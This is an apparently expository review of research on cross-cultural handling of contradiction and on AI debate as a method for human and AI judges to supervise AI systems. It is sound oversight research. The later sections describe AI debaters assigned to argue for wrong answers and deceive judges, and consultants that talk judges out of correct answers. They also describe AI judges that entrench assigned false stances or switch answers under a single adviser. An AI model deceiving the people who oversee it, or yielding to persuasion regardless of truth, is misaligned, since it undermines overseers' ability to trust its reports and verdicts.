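*On the Universality of Argumentative Reasoning* (Mercier, 2011) reviews these studies and concludes that any difference in how Easterners and Westerners deal with contradiction is superficial. Mercier has a stake in the answer because he defends the theory that reasoning evolved so that people could persuade others and evaluate others' arguments. That theory implies that people everywhere share these skills, and he says it would fail if whole cultures really shunned argument.

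According to Mercier, the proverb result seems to come from a design flaw, and it has been hard to replicate. He thinks the answers about everyday conflicts may reflect their subject matter. Chinese students may have sympathised with the mothers because their culture values respect for family, and with the demands of college because it values achievement at school. Neither attitude has much to do with tolerating contradictions.

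He also doubts that anyone can draw a general conclusion from arguments about God and falling objects. One of the critics he cites points out that the supposedly logical argument for God contradicts itself. It starts from the premise that nothing can cause its own existence, but concludes that there is a God who carries the reason for his existence in himself. Americans preferred this argument, even though they were supposed to be the group that objects to contradictions.

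Mercier suggests that the Chinese students may have cared less about the topics of the conflicting research findings. People who care about a topic tend to examine the arguments and so notice which is better, while those who don't care rely on simple cues, such as the authority of the source. If both sources seem equally authoritative, like the two psychologists in the example about families, people relying on that cue will rate both findings about the same.

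The materials also give this explanation some support. In the climate pair, the more plausible finding, that fuel use was likely to worsen global warming, came from a group of undergraduates, while the less plausible one, that temperatures had fallen, came from a meteorologist. In the diet pair, the more plausible finding came from a magazine survey and the less plausible one from a health organisation. A reader who relied on the source would have given the less plausible finding extra weight in both cases. That could help explain why the Chinese students rated the two findings about equally when they read both.

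If Mercier is right, Western and Chinese participants should each show either pattern, depending on how much the topic interests them. He cites preliminary experiments in which Western participants rated both findings equally when they were less interested, and Chinese participants favoured the stronger finding when they were more interested. Experimenters could then get debate judges from any culture to compromise less by giving them a reason to care about the answer.

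Mercier cites other evidence that doesn't fit the idea of a middle way. In research by Yates and colleagues, Chinese participants were more overconfident than Americans, apparently because they looked mainly for evidence that supported an answer they had already reached. A judge who does this will stay too close to her first opinion instead of compromising. Chinese philosophy also has a rule against contradiction. In a story from the third century BCE, a man sold shields that he said nothing could pierce and halberds that he said could pierce anything. Somebody exposed the contradiction, as an honest debater would, by asking what would happen if he used one of his halberds on one of his shields, and he had no reply.

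### Attempts to find the difference again

In *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?* (2015), Mercier, Zhang and colleagues tested other explanations for two of Peng and Nisbett's experiments, then ran a new experiment to test the theory. Overall, the Chinese and French participants behaved similarly, without the differences that Peng and Nisbett had reported. Mercier and colleagues describe these results as failed replications and say that earlier attempts by others had also failed. The theory is about Westerners in general, so it should apply to French participants as well as Americans. A failed replication counts against the large difference in the original study, but it can't rule out a small one.

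Van der Henst, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Dealing with contradiction in a communicative context*, studied how Japanese and French participants respond when another person contradicts their view. Both groups favoured their own position. If East Asians prefer the middle way, the Japanese participants should have compromised more than the French ones. Van der Henst and colleagues had predicted the result, because anyone who gives way whenever someone disagrees is easy to deceive. The result also fits research on advice, in which people usually stay too close to their own estimates.

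A debate judge may be in a similar position when she already has an opinion and one debater attacks it. The result is weaker evidence of how she would respond to two strangers disagreeing about a question on which she has no opinion.

Lee and Johnson-Laird (2006), in *Are There Cross-Cultural Differences in Reasoning?*, tested whether East Asians are worse at noticing contradictions. They gave logic problems to 20 students in Hong Kong and 20 at Princeton University. In one problem, participants learned that only one of these statements was true:

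- The man is very patriotic, or hot-blooded, or both.
- The man is hot-blooded and joins the army.

They also learned that the man was definitely hot-blooded and had joined the army. They had to describe him, or write "none" if no consistent description was possible. The correct answer is "none", because only one of the two statements can be true, and a hot-blooded man who joins the army makes both true.

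Most people missed this kind of contradiction. Hong Kong students gave the correct answer 15% of the time when the problems were in Chinese and 23% when they were in English, compared with 11% at Princeton. Across all the problems, the two groups didn't differ reliably. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, but the Hong Kong students showed no sign of being more willing to accept contradictions.

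In a second experiment, participants were told that a pilot who falls from a plane without a parachute dies, and had to explain why a particular pilot was still alive. They could use logic and answer that he didn't fall without a parachute, or use their knowledge of the world and suggest, for example, that the plane was on the ground. On average, the 30 Hong Kong students gave the logical answer 1.57 times out of three and the 21 Princeton students gave it 1.86 times, which was not a reliable difference. Both groups used logic more often if they had just done the problems from the first experiment. Lee and Johnson-Laird conclude that any cultural differences are in habits that people can easily change, not in the basic ability to reason.

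Both experiments test logic, but a debate judge also has to weigh evidence. Belief bias may matter more in that role. Lee and Johnson-Laird describe research by Norenzayan and colleagues, who reported that Koreans were more likely than Westerners to accept a conclusion because they already believed it. But Unsworth and Medin reanalysed the data and found no reliable difference.

### The defence, and the Dialectical Self Scale

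Spencer-Rodgers, Williams and Peng (2010), who defend the theory, write in *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* that a substantial amount of research has replicated and expanded on its core finding, which they describe as a difference in how far people see the world as contradictory and constantly changing. That finding is much broader than the claim that Chinese people compromise between two conflicting findings, so it could be true even if the narrower claim is false.

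The evidence about change looks stronger. *When in Rome Think Like a Roman* (Votruba and Kwan, 2018) describes experiments in which people saw graphs of trends such as cancer deaths or economic growth. East Asians were more likely than Westerners to predict that a trend would reverse. They were also more willing to buy shares whose price was falling, and the same pattern appeared among experienced investors. But a person can expect a trend to reverse without thinking that two contradictory statements are both true.

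Defenders also rely on the Dialectical Self Scale, a 32-item questionnaire. Most research had compared only East Asia and North America, so Zell (2017) gave the scale to college students in 19 nations or subnational groups (*Dialectical Thinking and Attitudes toward Action Inaction Beyond East Asia*). *The Dialectical Self Around the World* (Spencer-Rodgers, Major-Siciliano and colleagues, 2026) then combined 139 studies that had used the scale, with 23,629 participants from 28 countries.

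*East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* (Setionago, 2026) reports the highest scores in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong. Scores were also higher in countries with stronger Buddhist traditions or a history of rice farming, and they had changed little in two decades. They were unrelated to collectivism, so the scale doesn't simply measure how much people value the group. This doesn't answer Mercier's objection to the study of everyday conflicts, because answers about mothers and daughters could still reflect family values even if scores on this questionnaire don't.

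The results also don't fit a simple contrast between East and West. UC Santa Barbara's *Culture plays key role in people comfortable with contradiction and change* reports that many Western English-speaking countries scored near the middle of the scale, while Latin American countries such as Venezuela, Guatemala and Colombia tended to score lower. If the scale did predict how judges respond to contradictions, Americans would not be the most extreme case. Setionago adds that the figures are not a definitive ranking, because many countries had only one or a few studies and most participants were urban university students.

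A bigger limitation for debate is that the scale measures how contradictory and changeable people think they are. Spencer-Rodgers gives the example of a person who loves her partner and is sometimes driven crazy by him. Both feelings can be real, so she isn't contradicting herself. The road official in the bridge debate could feel the same way about her partner and still insist that the rust survey covered either the road bridge or the footbridge. To find out whether the scale predicts compromise, researchers would have to give it to judges and measure their credences before and after debates.

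Scores also vary widely within each country. Votruba and Kwan report that older people, and Americans from poorer backgrounds, tend to think more dialectically. The immediate setting matters too, as European Americans sometimes adopt a more dialectical style when they see a prominent Chinese cultural symbol. A judge's nationality is therefore a poor guide to how she will respond to a debate.

Neither side's evidence is fully independent. Peng co-wrote the original paper, the 2010 review and the 2026 analysis, and Mercier worked on two of the three experimental papers that found no cultural difference. A large study that the two sides designed together would be more convincing than another review by either.

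### What culture might mean for a debate judge

No participants in these studies judged a debate between AI systems, and the debate experiments described earlier were not designed to compare cultures. A cross-cultural comparison of debate judges may exist, but the studies here support only inferences about what it would show.

Suppose the results for conflicting research findings did carry over to debate. A Chinese judge and an American judge, each 70% confident in an answer, read an evenly matched debate. Both should stay at 70%, but the Chinese judge drops to 55% and the American rises to 85%. Neither changes their verdict. If they are right 70% of the time when they are 70% confident, both judges' average Brier scores worsen from 0.21 to about 0.23, so neither habit is better here.

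The habits matter more when the debate goes against the answer the judges favour. If the arguments favour the other answer by 3 to 1, both judges should lower their confidence from 70% to 44% and change their verdicts. The American may not lower it at all, and the Chinese judge may lower it only to 50% or just above it. Researchers who looked only at verdicts might find no difference between the two countries, even though the judges had made different mistakes.

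The difference may be smaller in real debates. The students in Peng and Nisbett's study could reasonably accept both findings, but a debate judge usually knows that only one answer is correct. Researchers can also pay her for accuracy, which gives her a reason to examine the arguments even if the topic doesn't interest her.

Asking judges to explain their verdicts might widen the differences between cultures. Mercier describes an experiment by Briley, Morris and Simonson in which people chose between three products. One was a compromise, while each of the others was much better in one respect and much worse in another. Americans and people from Hong Kong made similar choices until the experimenters asked them for reasons. Then the Americans chose the compromise less often and the people from Hong Kong chose it more often, apparently because each group picked what it found easiest to justify.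 Written explanations may make judges more careful, but they could also encourage judges to give whatever answer sounds reasonable in their culture.

To test this, researchers could show the same debates to judges in two countries and ask a random half of each group to explain their verdicts. They would need to record credences before and after, include judges who started on each side, and ask how much the topic mattered to them. They would also need to test the effect of language separately. Lee and Johnson-Laird's Hong Kong students got 42% of the logic problems right in English and 34% in Chinese, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

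Culture could also affect which arguments persuade judges, even if it doesn't affect how they handle contradictions. In *Cross-cultural differences in argumentation* (2009), Mercier cites older research in which arguments for a risky option persuaded people more easily in America than in China, though he warns that this may have changed. In the bridge debate, such a difference could give one debater an advantage before either had mentioned the inspection records. A system trained on verdicts from only one country could learn to rely on that advantage.

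## What human judges do in AI debates

Carro and colleagues cite two of the first experiments with human judges, from 2022, in which Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues later held longer debates about stories the judges couldn't read. Accuracy reached 84%, ten percentage points higher than after consultancies.

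Researchers have since used AI debaters and recruited judges who already had views on the subject. In two of these experiments, judges who heard both sides dropped wrong answers about three times as often as right ones. Judges who heard only one side were much worse at telling which answers to drop. Debate therefore seems to help people correct themselves, although many judges kept their wrong answers and some became more confident in them.

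### Why longer debates worked better

In their summary of this research, Carro and colleagues note that the early debates differed from the later ones in length and in who could read the text. Length matters because neither side can answer the other in a one-turn debate. Michael and colleagues found that a third of the judges who reached the wrong verdict had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters could not respond to the reasoning behind the verdict.

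Other mistakes had different causes, and more than one cause could apply to the same debate. In 46% of the debates with a wrong verdict, the honest debater left out important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29%, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held. These percentages are rough because there were only about 25 such debates.

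Michael and colleagues didn't tell judges to punish lies, but the judges usually decided firmly against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. Debate relies on this behaviour, which can also backfire, for example when a dishonest debater convinces the judge that the honest one has lied.

Most of these judges started near 50%, so their later credences show whether they moved far enough. When they gave a credence below 90% in a debate between people, they tended to be right more often than the credence implied, so they had moved too little, whether through under-reaction or compromise. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time, so they had moved too far.

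Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time after AI debates and 80% after AI consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new evidence per round as the human debaters, and judges thought it was worse at responding to its opponent. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

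Later AI debaters seem to have done better. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that non-expert human judges in an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) reached up to 88% accuracy on reading-comprehension questions. In that experiment too, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. According to Carro and colleagues, judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. That is encouraging because training would make debaters more persuasive whichever side they were on.

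### Judges who trusted or doubted the science on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. The sceptics thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Both groups judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks.

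In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds about whether a claim was true. They could cite both reliable and unreliable sources, which the judge couldn't look up. The judge could ask them questions. In each consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned answer. The judge answered "true" or "false" before and after each session, and rated her confidence from 0 to 100. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

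| Judges' accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven percentage points. This looks like the parallel persuasion that Guess and Coppock found with the death penalty, but it is weak evidence against polarisation because the groups started with similar accuracy, about 62% for sceptics and 64% for mainstream judges. Many of the claims fit either outlook, such as one about whether men have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus.

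Judges can also assess such claims accurately without changing their broader beliefs about the disease. A sceptic can learn from a debate that surgical masks work better than cloth ones and still think neither is worth wearing. Rahman and colleagues asked about these broader beliefs when they recruited the judges, but the table shows only how well the judges assessed individual claims, so it can't show whether any sceptic became less sceptical.

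Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies, but about half of that difference arose because consultancies made them less accurate. Sceptics improved under both methods, and their final accuracy was 4.7 points higher after debates, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Rahman and colleagues found that judges switched answers in about 60% of sessions where the consultant argued against the judge's first answer, although they write that judges often resisted a consultant who disagreed with them. Judges switched 75% of the time when the consultant was right and 51% of the time when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not enough to make it safe to rely on a single consultant.

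The comparison between debate and consultancy has a flaw. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. This doesn't explain why they became more accurate during the debates, but less careful judges might have gained less. The judges also averaged nearly nine debates each, so the 448 debates provide less evidence than they would if a different person had judged each one.

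### Confidence before and after the COVID-19 debates

Judges who were unsure at the start gained the most from debate. The rates that Rahman and colleagues report imply that debate raised accuracy by about 20 points among judges whose initial confidence was 40 or lower, 11 points among those between 40 and 70, and only one point among those above 70. The 20-point figure comes from only about 30 debates.

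Among judges who started out wrong, confident ones switched to the right answer a third of the time, compared with 62% of the least confident. This difference may be reasonable. Under Bayes' rule, a judge who is 90% sure of the wrong answer should change her verdict only if the debate favours the other side by more than 9 to 1, while a judge who is 55% sure needs only a little over 1.2 to 1.

Debate's clearest benefit was helping judges keep correct answers. Among judges who were confident and right, 13% switched to the wrong answer after a debate and 27% after a consultancy. Among the least confident, the figures were 12% and 41%.

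Rahman and colleagues also report that the judges' average Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 over the debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 over the consultancies. They give no formula with these figures, but on the usual definition, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges therefore started slightly worse than that baseline and ended slightly better than it after debates and much worse after consultancies.

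Even this comparison is rough, because some judges evidently didn't treat the confidence scale as a probability. Anyone who thinks her answer has a 30% chance of being right should choose the other answer. Yet judges who gave ratings of 40 or lower before a debate were right about 57% of the time. A judge who enters 0 to mean she is guessing will get a poor Brier score even though she reported her uncertainty honestly. Researchers could avoid this by asking for the probability that the claim is true, as Michael and colleagues did with their two answers.

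### Judges who start with a false belief

Carro and colleagues designed their questions so that judges with different general beliefs would disagree about the specific question under debate. For each of ten topics, they wrote one true and one false general statement, for example that engineers have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then wrote ten matching pairs of specific statements. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. Someone who thinks such aircraft never worked is likely to choose the second.

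Each judge chose a general statement and a specific one, read a debate about the two specific statements, and then chose again. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words. Nobody judged more than one debate, so they had no practice, unlike the COVID-19 judges. Of the 507 participants, 92 judged a debate alone and answered the same question afterwards, and 80 took part in a consultancy. Most of the others judged in groups.

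Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates, and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after consultancies. Only the rise was statistically significant.

| Judges' accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, true general belief | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false general belief | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy, true general belief | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, false general belief | 37.5% | 34.4% |

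These judges disagreed at the start, so the experiment is a better test of polarisation than the COVID-19 one. The accuracy of the judges with false beliefs more than doubled, whereas it should have fallen if the debates had polarised the two groups. The gap between the groups shrank from 42 points to 26. With fewer than 50 people in each group, neither group's gain was statistically significant by itself, and the judges with false beliefs had more room to improve.

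The gain is also easy to overstate. The debate judges got 53 of 92 answers right, and judges guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The debate judges had also started ten points below the consultancy judges by chance. And the question about supersonic flight should have been fairly easy to argue honestly, because the honest debater could point out that Concorde had carried paying passengers.

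Judges' confidence rose under both methods, from 58 to 68 on a scale from 0 to 100 after debates and from 57 to 73 after consultancies. Consultancy raised confidence more even though it did not make judges more accurate, so confidence was a misleading measure of which method worked better.

Confident verdicts were still more likely to be correct. Carro and colleagues combined these debate judges with others who had read a debate but not yet discussed it with a group. Overall, 61% of their verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those with a confidence of at least 85. Developers could therefore train only on confident verdicts, but they would have to discard almost three quarters of the verdicts and would still reward the wrong debater a quarter of the time.

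### Whether a correction spreads

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. After a debate about the ban on supersonic flights, for example, a judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. This should be easier for a judge who has learned that supersonic airliners existed, but not for one who has learned only which statement about the ban was right.

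Judges' accuracy was 50.6% on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% on the second, after it. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, noting that 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% that judges reached on the debated question. But 58.4% wasn't significantly better than guessing, and the difference between the two kinds of debate could plausibly have been as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction. The sample is too small to show whether the benefit carries over.

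The answer matters for training. Suppose the official in the bridge debate learns from the title page that the crane may cross, but is still certain that old bridges are unsafe. She will bring that false belief to the next debate about an old bridge, and an honest debater will have to overcome it again.

### When the AI's answer comes first

In the experiments with assigned sides, judges had no reason to trust one debater more than the other. But a judge who supervises a real AI system may already know which answer the system gave and that the system is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people in this position.

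In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers after chatting with the AI model GPT-3.5. Half of them also read a one-turn debate, meaning one AI-written argument for each answer. People who read the debates were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't. The AI alone was right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues compared each group only with the AI, so they didn't test whether the four-point difference between the groups was more than chance. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that very short debates help little.

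In the main experiment, which had no debates, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question they gave a credence, read an answer from GPT-4, gave another credence, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final credence. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

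Participants were no more accurate with the guidance (73%) than without it (74%), and they could have reached 75% by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. On average, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research than before it, even when those answers were wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of the paper, stresses that this happened under conditions designed to counteract the bias.

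Participants became more confident in wrong answers as evidence came in, although their confidence should on average have fallen. Their comments suggest why. Several had found nothing that contradicted GPT-4 and took this as a sign that it was right. That is reasonable only if their search would probably have turned up a contradiction if GPT-4 were wrong. An official who reads ten of the 400 pages of inspection records and finds no mention of rust has learned very little about the bridge. Experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

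The research was of some use, since participants moved less towards GPT-4's answers when those answers were wrong than when they were right. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, and if the easily available information on those questions happened to be misleading, even a careful reader might have become more confident in GPT-4's answers.

This is weak evidence about how well debate works, because nobody argued for the other answer. If anything, it illustrates the problem a second debater is supposed to solve, since that debater would have an incentive to find the contradiction and show it to the judge. But it does suggest that debate could go wrong if the judge knows or can guess which answer the AI system prefers, because she may start the debate favoring that answer. Recchia and colleagues call this "implicit consultancy". Experimenters could reduce it by hiding which debater is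 defending the system's own answer, although a judge may still be able to guess.

The experiment also sets a harder standard than consultancies in which the adviser is wrong half the time. A supervision method should do better than accepting whatever the AI says. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method had done this with human judges and a leading model that chose its own answer. Carro and colleagues' human judges were right 57.6% of the time after a debate, while the weaker AI models in the same study were right about 80% of the time before reading a debate.

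Outperforming the AI isn't enough either, because people can do so without noticing any of its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with an AI model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On general-knowledge questions, conversations that ended in a right answer had an average of 4.5 messages from the participant, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This can raise accuracy, but it stops working once the model can answer every question that the person can.

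### Correction, polarisation or compromise

The two experiments with prior beliefs can be compared by how often judges changed right answers to wrong ones and wrong answers to right ones. Both counts can be calculated from the percentages in the papers.

| | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
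| Science and technology, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Judges gave up wrong answers about as often after debates as after consultancies, in which they heard from a lone adviser. But they gave up right answers only half as often after debates in the first experiment, and a quarter as often in the second. A lone adviser can talk judges out of a right answer, and adding an opponent seems to prevent much of this.

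Some of this switching would have happened without any arguments, because people who are guessing may guess differently the second time. Neither debate row in the table has a control group that answered twice without seeing arguments. But guessing alone wouldn't make judges so much more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones.

Verdicts alone can't show whether these judges polarised, because two judges who give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question can move further apart only in their confidence. The COVID-19 study gives a hint of this. Mainstream judges who kept a wrong answer through a debate became about 10 points more confident in it, while sceptics who kept a right answer became about 17 points more confident. If two such judges had read the same debate, they would have ended further apart.

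This result is less alarming than it sounds because it leaves out the judges whom the debate persuaded. The judges who started out wrong and moved furthest towards the truth changed their answers, so those who kept theirs were bound to look stubborn. A fair test would average the credences of all the judges who started out wrong, whatever they decided in the end. The best available substitute is the comparison by general belief in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where the two groups moved closer together.

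Judges who compromise should become less confident rather than change their verdicts, but average confidence rose after debates in both belief groups that Carro and colleagues studied. Most of these judges therefore probably didn't settle in the middle, although their initial confidence was only 58 out of 100, which left little room for a drop. Michael and colleagues' judges showed stronger signs of caution, as they were often less confident than their accuracy justified. This could reflect mild compromise, or sensible wariness of two unfamiliar debaters, one of whom is always wrong.

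How well these findings apply to real supervision depends on who the judges are and what they judge. Most of the judges in these studies were paid online participants or, in Michael and colleagues' study, mainly members of a university debating team. They answered factual questions with one correct answer. None of the questions involved political views as entrenched as those on gun control, and none required judges to assess a long piece of work, such as a computer program.

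The debaters may matter more. When Michael and colleagues' judges heard skilled people instead of GPT-4, they did six points better in debates and six points worse in consultancies. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both were in the direction supporters of debate would predict. But nobody had trained the AI debaters in these experiments with human judges over thousands of rounds to persuade those judges. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that even their human debaters may have missed effective dishonest strategies or abandoned them too soon.

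## What AI judges do with contradictory arguments

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the debates that made people more accurate helped AI judges much less. Of eight models given no instruction about what to believe, one became significantly more accurate and one significantly less accurate. When the researchers told models to hold a true or a false belief, some moved further towards the belief they had been given. That looks like polarisation, but the models could also have been following the instruction.

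### Knowledge and assigned stances

A language model can have a prior belief in two senses. It learns facts from its training text, so it favours one answer when asked a question before the debate. A researcher can also assign it a stance, for example by telling it to answer from the perspective that engineers have never built reliable supersonic aircraft.

Claude Sonnet 4 answered 85% of the questions correctly before reading any debate, which left few mistakes to correct. Assigning it a false stance created more mistakes, lowering its accuracy to 13%.

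But a stance may not work like a belief. An actor playing a sceptic rejects good evidence because the part requires it, which doesn't show that the actor is biased. Similarly, a model that is told to think old bridges are unsafe, and then dismisses the title page in the bridge debate, may only be following instructions. Carro and colleagues note that researchers don't agree on what would count as a belief in a language model.

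The instructions to the judge also conflicted. The judge had to answer "authentically" from its stance and ignore its general knowledge when giving its final verdict, but it could revise the stance if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A judge could therefore follow the instructions whether it never changed its answer or changed it often. The researchers accept that this conflict may explain part of their results.

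The ban on general knowledge appeared only in the question asked after the debate. A judge with a false stance might therefore have used its general knowledge before the debate but not after it. Its accuracy would then fall even if the debate had no effect.

### Judges without an assigned stance

Each model judged about 100 questions twice, with the two debaters' arguments in opposite orders.

| Judge without an assigned stance | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
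|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. GPT-5.2 corrected 13 wrong answers and abandoned 2 right ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 5 and abandoned 17.

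Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. These models probably had most of the facts already. That explains why they gained little, but not why some lost accuracy, since a judge can always keep an answer it has good reason to believe.

One possible reason is that the AI judges gave the debate too much weight relative to what they already knew. Suppose debates favour the right answer 60% of the time, so each is 1.5-to-1 evidence for the answer it favours. A judge that is 85% sure of the right answer and reads a debate favouring the wrong one should become 79% sure and keep its verdict. If it relies on the debate alone, its accuracy drops from 85% to 60%. The 60% is illustrative, but it is close to the 57.6% accuracy that human judges reached with the same set of debates. Debates of this quality can improve the accuracy of people who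 start at 41% and still reduce that of a well-informed model.

### Judges with an assigned stance

The verdicts of two groups of judges can move apart even when their beliefs don't. The judges also reported their confidence, which allows a rough estimate of their credences. If a judge is right 90% of the time and is always 80% confident in its answer, its average credence in the right answer is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%. The credences in this table come from the same calculation, using the averages Carro and colleagues report.

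| Judge | Verdicts right, true stance | Verdicts right, false stance | Estimated credence in the right answer, true stance | Estimated credence in the right answer, false stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 80% → 78% | 26% → 25% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 77% → 80% | 32% → 28% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 82% → 84% | 26% → 34% |
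| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 96% → 96% | 10% → 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 95% → 94% | 9% → 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 92% → 75% | 11% → 21% | 81% → 65% | 24% → 34% |

Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts apart, though neither shift was statistically significant. Both shifts were larger when the judge answered a related question after the debate, and they were then significant before any correction for multiple tests. The same pattern appeared in all seven panel experiments, in the verdicts judges gave alone before any discussion. These runs reused the same debates and most used the same model, so Carro and colleagues are generous in calling them independent replications.

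However, Claude Sonnet 4 also became less confident, so its estimated credences hardly moved. By the earlier definition, only GPT-5.2 polarised, since its higher credence rose and its lower one fell. Both of GPT-4o's groups moved towards the right answer, which is parallel updating. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judges with a false stance improved the most, and its two groups moved much closer together.

These estimates assume that a judge is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. In the panel experiments, judges were between 4 and 13 points more confident when their answer matched their stance. Allowing for this would change the estimates by a few points, and could reduce GPT-5.2's estimated polarisation.

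Another check is the martingale property, under which a sound judge can't expect a debate to make it more confident in its own stance. Averaged over true and false stances, GPT-5.2's estimated credence in its own stance rose from 72% to 76%. A sound judge's average should have fallen, since half the stances were false and the truth usually has the better arguments. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 93% to 83%, while Claude Sonnet 4's stayed at about 77%. The test therefore suggests entrenchment in GPT-5.2, though it doesn't show whether the model became more convinced or more obedient.

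### How obedience could look like polarisation

The debates may have made it easier for judges to obey the stance they were given. Carro and colleagues required the debater defending the false statement to argue from the false general belief, and the other debater to argue from the true one. They did this because models that have learned to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. But it also meant that the debaters' arguments revealed which answer matched the judge's stance.

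In the question about supersonic flights in the 1970s, suppose the judge's stance is that such aircraft never worked. Before the debate, the judge may not infer that this stance favours research funding over a ban. One debater then argues that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. If the judge were only trying to follow its instructions, it would make fewer mistakes in applying its stance after reading this argument, whether the stance was true or false. The verdicts of judges with true stances and judges with false stances would therefore move apart.

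An experiment with the three small models gives this explanation some support. Besides giving instructions, the researchers tried to induce a stance by changing a model's internal activity. They found the direction in which that activity shifted when a model played a suitable character, such as a physicist or someone with a fear of flying. They then kept the activity from dropping below a set level in that direction, a method called persona capping.

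When an instruction gave Qwen2.5-7B a false stance, its accuracy fell from 44.7% before debates to 13.5% after them. With persona capping alone, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 54.4%, about the same drop as with no stance. The larger drop seems to have depended on the instruction. But persona capping barely gave Qwen the false stance to begin with, so the smaller drop may only reflect a weaker stance.

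Obedience can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same instructions and often abandoned a false stance. They may have made more use of the permission to revise it. Researchers could test for obedience by ending the role-play after the verdict and asking the model which answer is really correct. If the model then gives the right answer, it was probably following instructions.

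An obedient judge would still be a problem for debate, because developers have to give it some instructions about its task, and those may contain mistakes. If they tell a judge like GPT-5.2 that old bridges are generally unsafe, it might be more likely to reject the crane after an honest debater has made a good case for it.

### Giving in to a single adviser

In consultancies, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy moved towards 50%, falling where it had started higher and rising where it had started lower. The model was switching answers rather than becoming unsure, since its confidence in its answers was still between 77% and 80% afterwards.

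The consultant argued for each answer in separate sessions, so it opposed the judge's first answer in about half of them. The judge changed its answer in about a quarter of all sessions. If nearly all of those changes happened when the consultant disagreed with it, the judge switched in about half of the sessions where they disagreed. A judge that switches this often will abandon right answers as well as wrong ones, so its accuracy will move towards 50% wherever it starts.

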